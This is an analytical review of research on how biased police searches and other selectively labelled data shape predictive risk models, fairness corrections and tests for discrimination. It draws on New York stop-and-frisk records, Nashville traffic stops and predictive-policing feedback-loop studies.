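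The general rule concerns correlations among people who are alike on the model's other features. If a feature is positively correlated with the recorded label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse, leaving it out makes the model more accurate about the true outcome. The same holds if the feature is uncorrelated with the true outcome but still changes the prediction. (The proof requires the prediction to be linear in that feature.)

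An agency can measure the correlation with arrests, but it usually has to assume the correlation with offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real rearrest data for 25,918 felony cases but had to simulate the offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that, for a given age and arrest record, people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend, while including it helped when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

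The researchers had better data on health care, where programs for patients with complex needs often choose people by predicted medical costs. Costs understate the needs of black patients, who have less access to care. The dataset, a synthetic version of real patient records, also includes patients' later health, so the researchers could check the predictions against actual need. At every program size they tried, a model that left out past costs and demographics found more high-need patients and enrolled more black patients than a model that included them.

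### Leaving group membership out of the model

Including group membership as a feature can make a Y·S model less accurate. In the example with two identical groups, the Y·S model at τ = 0.2 predicts 0.24 for disfavoured people of type A and 0.10 for white people of that type, although both have a true risk of 0.30. Without group membership, and with equal numbers in both groups, it predicts 0.17 for everyone of type A. The predictions become less accurate for the disfavoured group but much more accurate for white people, and the average squared error falls from about 0.022 to 0.017.

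Many agencies leave out race because the law may forbid its use. A model trained on the searched sample then predicts E[Y | X, S = 1]. If the recorded features reveal a person's group exactly, bias reversal holds as before. Otherwise, members of both groups with the same recorded features get the same prediction, so extra searches of one group affect predictions for the other.

Rambachan and Roth illustrate this with a single recorded feature, X, that is either 0 or 1. Nearly all white people have X = 1, and nearly all members of the disfavoured group have X = 0. For example, suppose each group has 1,000 people, and that 900 white people have X = 1 and 900 members of the disfavoured group have X = 0. Officers have searched 100 people with X = 1 and found contraband on 50. They then become more biased and search 25 more people with X = 1, all from the disfavoured group, and find contraband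 on five. The predicted chance of finding contraband on someone with X = 1 drops from 0.50 to 0.44. The average prediction therefore drops by 5.4 percentage points for white people but only 0.6 points for the disfavoured group, even though officers treated white people the same as before.

If c_min is 0.45, the rule stops flagging people with X = 1, which spares 900 white people and 100 members of the disfavoured group, so both flagged shares fall. With a fixed threshold and officers who judge risk correctly, neither share can rise, because the extra people whom more biased officers search always have a lower risk than everyone already searched. This is true even when the groups are pooled.

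With a fixed number of searches, the flagged share of the disfavoured group can rise. Suppose the prediction for X = 0 is 0.47 and the agency can search 1,000 people. Before the extra searches, it picks everyone with X = 1, including 10% of the disfavoured group. Afterwards, it picks everyone with X = 0, including 90% of that group. This extends Rambachan and Roth's example, which they use only to make a point about the gap in average predictions. An agency with a fixed number of searches and a model that ignores race therefore can't rely on bias reversal, even if it uses the "right" label.

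### Stereotypes and uneven judgement

Rambachan and Roth don't analyze stereotypes, or judgement that is less accurate for one group, so what follows is inference from their model.

A taste for searching a group lowers the threshold evenly, so officers add people in descending order of risk. A stereotype can lead them to add people in a different order. Suppose officers wrongly connect some way of dressing with contraband, and the data don't record clothes. In type A, the people with a risk of 0.1 dress that way conspicuously, and the people with a risk of 0.4 do so slightly. Accurate officers search only the people at 0.5. Officers with a moderate stereotype also search the people at 0.1, and the prediction drops from 0.50 to 0.30. Officers with a stronger stereotype search the people at 0.4 as well, and the prediction rises to 0.33. If c_min is 0.32, the rule flags type A when there is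 no stereotype, doesn't flag it when the stereotype is moderate, and flags it again when the stereotype is strong.

The prediction stays below 0.50 throughout. When a stereotype only adds searches, the extra people searched are always ones an accurate officer would have left alone, so the comparison with no stereotype still favours the group. But a stereotype may also lead officers to overlook members of the group who don't fit it, and then even that comparison can stop favouring the group.

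If officers are simply worse at reading one group's behaviour, the model makes lower predictions for that group, and an automated search rule treats it more leniently. In hiring, the same problem harms the group. A manager who can't tell a group's good applicants from its bad ones hires closer to the group's average, so the model predicts worse performance for the group and recommends fewer of its members. Whether uneven judgement leads to reversal or inheritance may therefore depend on whether being selected is a burden or a benefit.

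### Officers who can override the rule

The flagged share describes whom the agency searches only if officers follow the rule. If they treat the score as advice, their own beliefs again influence whom they search.

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, model a person who combines a prediction with prior beliefs. Suppose an officer thinks one group's risk is 20 percentage points higher than the other's, when the real difference is five. A score that ignores group membership may correct the officer's estimate of the average risk, but it contains no information about the difference between the groups, so the officer still believes the gap is 20 points. Separate scores for the two groups would move that belief towards five. With enough data, leaving group membership out of the score therefore leads to a larger disparity in the officer's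 decisions than including it, even though both groups then receive the same scores.

They also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people guessed how others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, education and gender, and the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower on average, although the women had done better. The difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero when participants saw separate averages for men and women.

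The result is less clear-cut than it sounds, because participants had mostly misjudged how education and age relate to scores for each gender, and showed little sign of rating women below men with similar profiles. Among profiles balanced for age and education, the separate averages widened the gap in ratings, this time in women's favour. The analysis is also preliminary, and guessing maths scores online is quite different from carrying out a police stop.

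Officers with a taste for searching one group are a different case, because better information doesn't remove that taste. The last section showed that searched-sample predictions are never below the threshold that officers applied, which is c − τ for the disfavoured group and c for everyone else. So if these officers trust the scores and apply their old thresholds, they will search every type in both groups. In the example with τ = 0.2 and c_min at 0.42, the rule flags only half the disfavoured group, but the officers need only a score of 0.25 to search its members, so the bias reversal in the scores doesn't carry over to their searches. No study here tests this on real officers, who might well distrust scores that seem too high.

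### Retraining on the rule's own searches

Once an agency uses a rule, the rule affects which outcomes enter the next round of training data. The best-known argument that this makes bias worse is in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company whose software predicts where crime will occur, on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Drug arrests there were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. The algorithm would have led police to target black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

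In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The crimes police found went back into the data, and the algorithm predicted a growing share of crime in the places it had already targeted.

Critics pointed out that PredPol wasn't used to predict drug crimes and that Oakland didn't use the software. In *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, published by The Appeal, the two researchers answered that they needed a crime for which there was some evidence from outside police files, and that Oakland had approved $158,400 for the software before the police cancelled the contract. Another weakness, which Lum acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, is that the comparison assumes drug users commit drug crimes where they live.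 The 20% figure is also an assumption.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) turned the argument into a proof in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model is an urn with red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for another. Each day, the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in the first neighbourhood and 11% in the second, then in the long run the officer goes only to the second. If the rates are equal, the split of visits settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn started with.

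Crimes reported by residents reduce this effect but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the crimes that officers find in places they visit often. If police go somewhere 90% of the time, the system would drop 90% of the incidents they discover there. In simulations, this brought the predictions back to roughly the right proportions.

The urn counts finds, not the visits it took to make them. A neighbourhood that nobody visits adds nothing, as if it had no crime. This is the Y·S label, so it isn't surprising that this literature finds bias getting worse. If the police divided finds by visits, they would get 10% and 11%, as long as they kept visiting both places.

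The same distinction matters for a rule that flags people. Suppose the agency searches everyone the rule flags, leaves everyone else alone, and retrains on the results, while keeping its old predictions for types it no longer searches. In the two-type example with two identical groups, this leads to very different results for the two labels:

| | Label Y, c_min = 0.35 | Label Y·S, c_min = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
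| Disfavoured group flagged at first, τ = 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| White people flagged at first | 100% | 50% |
| Disfavoured group flagged after retraining | 50% | 100% |
| White people flagged after retraining | 50% | 50% |

With label Y, one round of retraining removes the officers' influence completely. The agency now searches everyone in the flagged types, so it learns those types' true risks. The rule was also right not to flag the other types. The original predictions were never too low, so any type with a prediction below c_min also has a true risk below c_min. The retrained rule correctly flags type B and not type A in both groups, whatever the starting τ.

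With label Y·S, the officers' bias becomes permanent. Based on their records, the predicted value for white members of type A was only 0.10, so the rule doesn't flag them and the agency doesn't search them. This label counts unsearched people as innocent, so the next model still has data on them and predicts zero. Meanwhile, the agency keeps searching disfavoured members of the same type, who have the same true risk.

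This reasoning is an inference from Rambachan and Roth's model. The good result for label Y holds only if the agency searches enough people to estimate each type's risk well and the population doesn't change. If officers choose whom to search among the people flagged, the searched sample is again riskier than the rest, and the overestimates remain.

The model also has to estimate the types separately. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go otherwise. In its example, there are two types of people, and everyone has a positive outcome, such as repaying a loan. The model has one adjustable number, and increasing it raises the first type's score and lowers the second's. The model accepts only the first type, which makes up 10% of the population, so it is retrained only on their positive outcomes. This pushes the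 number as high as it can go. Training on everyone's outcomes would push it down to zero, the lowest value allowed.

Newer simulations also suggest that feedback doesn't always work against the group one would expect. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with PredPol's method and with simpler maps of crime hot spots. Both produced feedback loops, and in some settings the extra police went to white neighbourhoods. On average, PredPol's method was more accurate and treated black and white neighbourhoods more equally, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period.

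Field evidence on feedback is much thinner. Semsar and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Brantingham, Mohler and others that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. It found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two kinds of days. But the analysts and the algorithm both chose areas from police records, and the trial didn't track where patrols became concentrated after long use of the algorithm.

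## Two studies of New York stop-and-frisk data with opposite conclusions

Two pairs of researchers have trained models on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk program to study how biased policing affects the resulting rules. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, concluded that such a rule would keep treating the same groups unfairly, even after a standard fairness correction. Rambachan and Roth (2020) concluded that more bias in the searches makes the rule more lenient towards black people. Both conclusions can be true, and together they suggest that a fairness correction can turn bias reversal into bias inheritance.

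### Undoing searches to simulate bias

Rambachan and Roth made artificial versions of the records from 2008 to 2013, because no one can observe those same years with more or less biased officers. They took the roughly 350,000 stops in which officers searched someone, kept those of African Americans and non-Hispanic white people, and split them at random into two parts.

They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the first part of the data. It estimates the chance of finding contraband from the recorded features X, race, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, which serves as U. This model stands in for an officer's judgement.

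They then applied the model to each person in the second part and compared the estimate with a threshold for that person's group, c₁ for black people and c₀ for white people. The difference c₀ − c₁ is the bias parameter τ. If the estimate was above the threshold, they kept the search. If not, they "undid" it by hiding the outcome and treating the person as someone the officer had let go. They then trained new models on the altered records, leaving out the stated reasons.

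They repeated this for many pairs of thresholds. Under every pair, half of the second part is searched, but the percentage of those searches that are of black people varies from 80% to 95%. For each pair, they trained a model on each of the three labels from the last section and calculated the fraction of black people it places in the top half of predicted risk.

| Label | Training data | Fraction of black people in the top half as τ rises |
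|---|---|---|
| Y | People still searched | Falls |
| S | Everyone in the second part | Rises |
| Y·S | Everyone in the second part | Rises |

All three curves go in the direction the theorems predict. But Corollary 1 uses a fixed threshold, whereas the top half holds a fixed number of people, so white people have to replace any black people who leave it. If white people made up 15% of the data, for example, between 41% and 59% of black people would have to be in the top half, while anywhere from 0% to 100% of white people could be.

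Theorem 1 also assumes that officers treat white people the same way however biased they are against black people. In the simulation both thresholds move, because the total number of searches is fixed and every extra search of a black person replaces a search of a white person. Suppose two groups of equal size each contain equal numbers of people with risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, all of whom look alike in the data. Unbiased officers who search half of everybody search those at 0.3 and 0.4, and the model predicts 0.35 for both groups. Biased officers also search black people at 0.2, and to keep the total the same they don't search white people at 0.3. The prediction for black people drops to 0.30, and the prediction for white people rises to 0.40. Half of this gap comes from searching white people less. Rambachan and Roth's falling curve combines the two effects, and they don't report them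 separately.

### What the simulation can and can't test

The simulated officers apply an exact threshold to a statistical estimate of risk, as Theorem 1 assumes, so the simulation could not show that real officers behave differently. It includes no officers who rely on stereotypes or who are occasionally wildly wrong.

The simulation tests two conditions that the proof leaves out. Real agencies have limited data, and they use models like logistic regression, which force a simple pattern on it. The predicted effect still appeared under both conditions, although Rambachan and Roth say that limited data deserves more attention. The simulation also suggests that ordinary police paperwork contains enough of the right kind of information for bias reversal to occur. If the stated reasons had added nothing to X in predicting who had contraband, the curve for label Y should have been roughly flat.

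A bigger limitation is that the simulation includes only people whom real officers chose to search. The "unsearched" people are those whose searches Rambachan and Roth treated as if they hadn't happened, and the millions who were stopped but not searched are left out. Any bias the real officers had is also already in the data, so even at τ = 0, where the simulated officers treat both groups alike, they choose from people whom real officers may have picked unequally. The information that real officers used but never wrote down is still missing, so the model that stands in for their judgement is itself trained on a selected sample.

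Selection starts with the stop, before any search. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, point out that stop records may be a product of racial bias, so studies that begin with people already stopped can greatly underestimate discrimination in what police do next. Kallus and Zhou tried to account for selection at this earlier stage.

### Why a fairness correction can fail outside the data

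Kallus and Zhou consider a rule that somebody has already tried to make fair. They use a popular correction by Hardt, Price and Srebro, which sets a separate threshold for each group so that error rates are equal. In the version called equal opportunity, the rule wrongly flags the same fraction of innocent people in every group. (Kallus and Zhou code innocence as 1, so they call these errors false negatives. When Y = 1 means contraband, they are false positives.)

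An agency can equalize these rates only among the people in its records, but it will apply the rule to other people as well. Kallus and Zhou use the term "residual unfairness" for the unfairness that appears when the agency applies the corrected rule to the wider population.

Their Proposition 1 is simple arithmetic. Suppose the corrected rule wrongly flags 11% of innocent people in each of two groups in the records. If the rate in the wider population is 6 points lower for one group and 2 points lower for the other, the rates there are 5% and 9%. The 4-point gap equals the difference between the two changes because both groups started at the same rate.

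How much a group's rate changes depends on how the police chose the people in the records. Suppose they stopped white people only on strong signs of a weapon but stopped black people on weak ones. The innocent white people in the records look riskier than innocent white people in general, so the agency needs a high threshold to keep its error rate for them at 11%. Outside the records, nearly all innocent white people fall below that threshold. The innocent black people in the records look more like ordinary black residents, or even less risky, so the agency sets a lower threshold for them, which protects innocent black people outside the records less, or not at all. Kallus and Zhou call this unequal treatment by the police "disparate benefit of the doubt".

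Proposition 2 covers the extreme case, where the innocent people in the records look riskier than innocent people in general in one group, and less risky in the other. In that case, no corrected rule is unfair to the first group, and at least one is unfair to the second.

Kallus and Zhou admit that this condition may be too strong in practice. Police who want to find weapons will tend to stop riskier-looking people of every group, so both groups' error rates should be lower in the population than in the records. They show in Proposition 4 that the second group still fares worse in this case if its rate falls by less than the first group's across the range of thresholds the agency might use.

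They describe the result as "bias in, bias out", because the harm falls on the group that police gave less benefit of the doubt. But that group can be an unexpected one. In an appendix, they divide records of accepted credit card applicants at the median age, about 32. The correction is unfair to younger people over a range of thresholds when they delete the tenth of applicants with the lowest incomes, but unfair to older people when they delete the tenth with the lowest income per dependent.

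Police can also over-police a group without causing residual unfairness. If they stopped black people three times as often as white people but chose at random within each group, the records would contain too many black people, but those people would be typical of their group. Proposition 7 shows that the correction would then work as well in the population as in the records. Residual unfairness arises when selection also depends on other features, such as the neighbourhood.

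### From stops to the whole city

For their case study, Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression to estimate whether a search would find an illegal weapon, using stops in which the officer suspected the person of carrying one. Its features include the precinct, the person's sex, the location of the stop and 30 reasons for suspicion that officers can tick. They adjusted the resulting rule to satisfy equal opportunity across five racial groups, then estimated what would happen if police used it to choose people to stop and search anywhere in New York.

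| Group | Innocent people wrongly flagged, stop data | Innocent people wrongly flagged, city | Weapon carriers missed, stop data | Weapon carriers missed, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, non-Hispanic | 11% | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 19% | 13% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 26% | 22% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 13% | 12% |

An auditor with only the stop data would find that the rule wrongly flags innocent people at the same rate in each group. Across the city's population, it would wrongly flag innocent white Hispanic people at nearly twice the rate of innocent non-Hispanic white people. It would also miss a larger share of white weapon carriers than of black ones, although the two shares were equal in the stop data.

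Kallus and Zhou also tried a stricter correction, equalized odds, which makes both kinds of error equal across groups. In the stop data, the rule wrongly flags 14% of innocent people in every group. In the city, it wrongly flags 15% of innocent white people, 17% of black people, 19% of black Hispanic people and 22% of white Hispanic people. The gaps are smaller but in the same direction.

Kallus and Zhou had no records of people whom police didn't stop, so they estimated these city figures by weighting each stop. If people of one race in one precinct make up 2% of the city but 1% of the stops, each of those stops counts double. They took population figures from 2010 census data and let no stop count more than ten times.

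The calculation makes two assumptions. The first is that, within a precinct and racial group, the people police stopped have the same other features as residents in general, including the reasons for suspicion. Ordinary residents would then carry a suspicious object or make furtive movements as often as the people police chose to stop. The second is that labels are missing at random, meaning that people with the same race and recorded features are equally likely to have a weapon whether or not police stopped them.

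The assumption about features is probably the weaker one. Most people are innocent, both among those stopped and in the city as a whole, so a moderate mistake about weapon rates would have little effect on the fraction of innocent people flagged. A mistake about how often ordinary residents look suspicious could change that fraction a lot.

Each figure in the table covers a single racial group, so the weights can change it only by changing how much each precinct counts. The rise from 11% to 20% for white Hispanic people must therefore come from the difference between where they live and where police stop them. For example, if police in quiet precincts stop only people who look very suspicious, the weights count those few stops many times, as if everyone who lives there looked just as suspicious. This raises the estimated number of innocent people flagged.

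The table shows signs of a problem like this. If police tend to stop people who look riskier than average, innocent residents should be flagged less often than the innocent people in the stop data. But Kallus and Zhou estimate that innocent people are flagged more often in the city than in the stop data for four of the five groups, and less often for none. Their case study is good evidence that equal error rates among stopped people needn't carry over to anyone else, but much weaker evidence about the size of the gaps.

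### How both conclusions can hold

Rambachan and Roth don't claim to refute Kallus and Zhou's paper. They cite it as a study of rules with a fairness correction, and they limit their own theorems to models trained without one. The two analyses also differ in other ways.

| | Rambachan and Roth's simulation | Kallus and Zhou's case study |
|---|---|---|
| People the rule judges | People officers had already searched | All residents of the city |
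| Officers' stated reasons | Left out of the model, to act as U | Included in the model |
| Unrecorded information about risk | Necessary for bias reversal | Assumed not to matter |
| Fairness correction | None | Equal error rates |
| Finding | A change as τ rises | A gap at one level of bias |

Even the groups are different. Kallus and Zhou found the widest gap for white Hispanic people, whom Rambachan and Roth dropped from their data.

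The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because they are of different kinds. Suppose a rule trained on the actual stops flags 14% of innocent black people and 11% of innocent white people. If the police had been less biased, the resulting rule might have flagged 18% of innocent black people. The actual rule would then be unfair to black people, as Kallus and Zhou found, but police bias would also have made it more lenient toward them, as Rambachan and Roth's theory predicts. Kallus and Zhou have data only for the bias that New York's police actually had, so they can't rule this out.

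The fairness correction matters too, because it can reverse the effect of τ. For instance, in the earlier example with types A and B, the disfavoured group and white people are identical. Half of each group is type A, with risks from 0.1 to 0.5, and half is type B, with risks from 0.2 to 0.6. The search cost c is still 0.45, but the agency now sets c_min at 0.52. The model predicts a risk of 0.50 for white people of type A and 0.55 for those of type B, so the rule flags only type B. It flags 64% of the innocent white people whom officers searched, but 46% of all innocent white people.

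The agency now applies the equal-opportunity correction by adjusting the disfavoured group's threshold until the rule also flags 64% of the innocent people searched in that group. The rule reaches exactly 64% by flagging all of type B and a random part of type A.

| Bias τ | Disfavoured group flagged, no correction | Disfavoured group flagged, with correction | All innocent members of the disfavoured group flagged, with correction | All innocent white people flagged |
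|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 58% | 55% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 57% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 67% | 64% | 46% |

As the officers become more biased, the disfavoured group's flagged share falls without the correction, as Corollary 1 implies, but rises with the correction.

Both effects come from the extra low-risk people whom more biased officers search. These people lower the model's predictions for the group, which produces bias reversal. Most of them are innocent, and many belong to type A, the less risky type. Type A's share of the group's searched innocents rises from 36% at τ = 0 to 54% at τ = 0.4. A rule that flagged only type B would wrongly flag a falling share of the searched innocents, so the agency also flags some of type A to make up the difference. In the white searched sample, type A is still rare among the innocents because officers give white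 people the benefit of the doubt.

The agency had reason to worry about the uncorrected rule. At τ = 0.2, that rule flags half of all white people and nobody in the disfavoured group, although the groups are identical. Flagging only type B in both groups would have treated them equally. The correction moves the rule in that direction but goes too far, because the agency measures the rule's errors on two samples that officers selected by different standards.

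This example is inferred by combining the two models, and neither paper contains it. Other numbers could give a smaller effect. Still, it means an agency can't expect bias reversal to remain after a correction that relies on the searched sample.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) is more favourable to such corrections. It finds settings in which equal opportunity still provides the intended fairness despite selective labelling of the disadvantaged group. In its experiments with FICO credit scores, a lender who only maximized profit would have rejected every black applicant even at fairly low rates of bias in the data, and every fairness correction tested prevented this. Even an imperfect correction may therefore be much better than none when the uncorrected rule is this extreme.

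### Later work on stop records

Nobody seems to have replicated either study. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, lists five papers that used the New York records. One is Kallus and Zhou's, and none of the other four repeats their analysis or Rambachan and Roth's. Lack of access to data doesn't explain this, since the police department publishes its stop records from 2003 onwards and the blog post *stop and frisk data* (2020) links to a cleaned version.

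Ren, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety*, come closest in subject. They used New York stops from 2018 and 2019 and treated the officer's decision to search as the source of selection. They counted anyone arrested or given a summons as guilty. This outcome is available for people who weren't searched too, but it depends on police decisions in a way that finding contraband doesn't.

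In their data, officers searched black people far more than other groups, and black people had the lowest rate of guilt in this sense among both the searched and the unsearched. A lower search threshold for black people would produce both patterns. It moves the riskiest unsearched people into the searched group, where they are the least risky, so the average risk falls in both groups. But the data would look the same if the black people whom police stopped offended at a lower rate.

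Ren and colleagues also trained prediction models and tried to remove the effect of selection by reweighting stops by how likely each was to lead to a search. In the pooled data, standard reweighting narrowed the gap between racial groups' flagged shares from 7.2 to 6.4 percentage points. It also narrowed the gap in both halves of 2019 but widened it in both halves of 2018. Ren and colleagues never varied how biased the officers were, so their results can't confirm or refute bias reversal.

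Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, used New York records to estimate how risk varies among the black, Hispanic and white people whom police stopped. They did this to check an assumption behind a test of officers' decisions. They too did not compare rules trained on more biased searches with rules trained on less biased ones.

*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2024) analyzes 2.6 million traffic stops in Nashville. Officers searched about 4% of the drivers and found contraband in roughly a fifth of the searches. Unlike Kallus and Zhou, Khan and colleagues allow for unrecorded information that affects both the search and the outcome.

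To separate the decision to search from the driver's actual risk, Khan and colleagues use the precinct as a variable that affects only the search. This works only if drivers of the same age, sex and race, stopped for the same reason, are equally likely to carry contraband in every precinct. Kallus and Zhou's model, by contrast, uses the precinct to predict who has a weapon.

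## What records of human searches show about officers' thresholds

Bias reversal requires that officers search one group at a lower threshold and use unrecorded information. Rambachan and Roth's simulation assumed both. Police records provide fairly strong evidence that many officers search black and Hispanic people at a lower threshold. They provide much less evidence about officers' use of unrecorded information, which most studies of discrimination treat as a nuisance.

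### Comparing hit rates

The best-known method is Becker's outcome test. If officers apply one threshold to everybody, the least suspicious people they search have about the same risk in every group. If they lower the threshold for one group, they also search less risky members of it, which usually lowers its hit rate. Under the test, a lower hit rate for one group therefore counts as evidence of bias against it. The same pattern also produces bias reversal.

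But a hit rate averages over everyone officers searched, while the threshold determines only how low the risk of the least suspicious of them can be. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In an earlier example, the disfavoured group's risks (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6) were more spread out than white people's (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5). Unbiased officers with a threshold of 0.45 search two-fifths of the disfavoured group and find contraband 55% of the time. They search one-fifth of the white people and find it 50% of the time, so the outcome test wrongly indicates bias against white people. The result is the same at τ = 0.1, when officers are biased against the disfavoured group, because lowering its threshold to 0.35 adds nobody to the search. At τ = 0.2, officers also search people with a risk of 0.3, and the group's hit rate drops to 47%, below the 50% for white people.

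### Adding search rates

Gaebler and Goel propose a "robust outcome test", which indicates bias against a group only if officers search its members more often and those searches find contraband less often. In the example, the test is inconclusive when τ is 0 or 0.1, because officers search the disfavoured group more but their searches also succeed more often. At τ = 0.2, they search 60% of the group and succeed less often, so the test correctly indicates bias.

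The test's proof relies on a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. When everyone police stop is sorted by risk, as judged from all the information the officer has, the share who belong to a particular group must either never fall or never rise as risk goes up. One group is then riskier than the other all along the scale. If officers used the same threshold for both groups, they would search the riskier group at least as often, and those searches would find contraband at least as often.

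If officers search one group more often and succeed less often, their threshold for that group must be lower, and an auditor can conclude this without knowing which group is riskier. Under a shared threshold, the more-searched group would have a hit rate at least as high as the other's if it were riskier, and a search rate no higher than the other's if it were less risky. A more general version of the proof covers officers whose chance of searching rises gradually with risk, provided they respond to risk in similar ways for both groups.

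The condition can fail when officers judge one group more accurately than the other. It fails in the example above, so the test's correct answers there were not guaranteed. Gaebler and Goel give a lending example that also applies to searches. In the search version, officers use a threshold of 50% for everybody, but they search 50% of one group, with a hit rate of 62%, and 38% of the other, with a hit rate of 67%. The test would indicate bias against the group that officers search more, even though there is none, because poor judgement about a group can look like a lower threshold.

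Gaebler and Goel found that the condition was roughly true in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. In simulations based on these data, the test was nearly always right when it gave an answer. They acknowledge that their risk estimates are approximate, because they lacked some of the information decision-makers used and the outcomes for some people.

Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated bias against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and it was inconclusive for nearly all the others. In about a third of the agencies, the standard outcome test indicated that officers searched white people at a lower threshold than black people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given other research on policing.

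In the 33 agencies, searches of black people had a lower hit rate, so a model an agency trained on its searches with race as its only input would give black people lower scores than white people. In the third of agencies where the standard test gave the opposite result, such a model would give black people higher scores, but neither pattern is a test of bias reversal.

The robust outcome test uses only two rates for each group, so it is practical where records are poor, but it reveals nothing about unrecorded information. Poor records also make its condition hard to check. California police record many details only when they carry out a search, so Gaebler and Goel couldn't estimate risk well enough to check the condition there.

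### Comparing people at equal risk

With better records, an analyst can compare how often officers search people who are equally likely to be carrying something. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) did this for 2.2 million New York stops from 2008 to 2011 in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. They estimated each person's chance of having a weapon from everything in the records, including race and signs of suspicious behaviour the officer noted, then compared search rates among people with similar estimates. Officers searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people of similar estimated risk.

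The gap was much larger than in an ordinary regression that holds every recorded feature constant. Such a regression can hide bias by controlling for too much. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion, though the diploma had little to do with performance. A regression that compared only workers with the same education would miss the harm the requirement did to black workers. Jung and colleagues' method controls for a feature only to the extent that it predicts the outcome.

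Gaebler and Goel describe officers who search more readily in areas with many minority residents but treat everyone within an area alike. Controlling for neighbourhood would hide this bias in the same way. If an automated rule's model includes neighbourhood as a feature, the extra searches lower its predictions for everyone in those areas, including white residents.

Selective labels also affect risk adjustment, because the risk estimates come from the searched sample and are therefore the same kind of prediction that bias reversal distorts. In the earlier example with two identical groups and types A and B, officers with τ = 0.2 search 80% of type B in the disfavoured group, and the model estimates these people's risk at 0.45. The white people with the closest estimate, 0.50, belong to type A, and officers search 20% of them. Comparing these search rates gives a gap of 60 percentage points,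 but the gap among people of the same type is only 40. So if officers use unrecorded information, risk adjustment can exaggerate a real bias.

Jung and colleagues therefore also tested how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect searches and outcomes to overturn their result. They concluded that the result appears robust even to substantial unrecorded differences. A later version of the work, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, calculates the largest and smallest possible disparity for a given average gap between true and estimated risk. Unrecorded information can create such a gap, but the analyst has to assume its size because search records don't show how large the gap is.

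Grossman, Nyarko and Goel made a similar comparison in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, using about 1.5 million California stops from 2022. They too found that police searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people of comparable estimated risk. They also estimated that searching everyone above a chosen level of risk could find more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. That policy is an automated search rule, and its estimated benefits depend on predictions for people nobody searched. The New York comparison is probably more reliable, because California police are so selective in the details they record.

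### Modelling searches and outcomes together

Khan and colleagues model Nashville traffic stops with one equation for whether the officer searches a driver and another for whether the driver has contraband, instead of taking risk estimates from the searched sample. Their model allows unrecorded information to affect both.

Officers were more likely to search black drivers than white drivers with the same recorded features. In the contraband equation, the coefficients were almost the same, 2.61 for black drivers and 2.54 for white drivers. Because the method corrects for who was searched, this result is better read as an estimate that similar black and white drivers carry contraband about equally often than as equal hit rates, which is how Khan and colleagues interpret it. A positive τ would produce this pattern of more searches at equal risk. However, the standard errors are about 0.25, so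 a moderate difference in either direction is possible.

This approach allows for unrecorded information but doesn't show how much of it officers use. Khan and colleagues report the effects of recorded features, but not how strongly the unrecorded influences on searches are related to the unrecorded influences on contraband, and bias reversal depends more on that relationship. The few recorded features are unlikely to have determined which 4% of drivers officers searched, but officers may also have chosen partly at random or for reasons unrelated to contraband. Finding out whether they used unrecorded signs of contraband requires knowing whether searched drivers were more likely to carry it than similar drivers whom officers let go.

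The threshold test estimates the thresholds themselves. It assumes that each group's risks follow a curve of a particular form, then finds the curve and threshold that best fit how often officers searched members of the group and how often those searches found something. Jung and colleagues point out that the estimates depend partly on those assumptions.

Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, show how unstable the estimates can be. They applied the test to New York officers' decisions to stop people, using records from 2008 to 2012. Some hours of the day are light for part of the year and dark for the rest, and the risks among people on the street at those hours should be about the same either way. But the test's estimates of risk in daylight and darkness differed sharply.

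Yuan and Ye's own version uses one risk curve for both daylight and darkness and doesn't allow thresholds to be higher in the dark. In simulations with known thresholds, it detected more of the biased precincts than the original test but estimated the thresholds less accurately. They attribute the original's accuracy to overfitting. Even so, an auditor needs accurate thresholds to estimate the size of τ.

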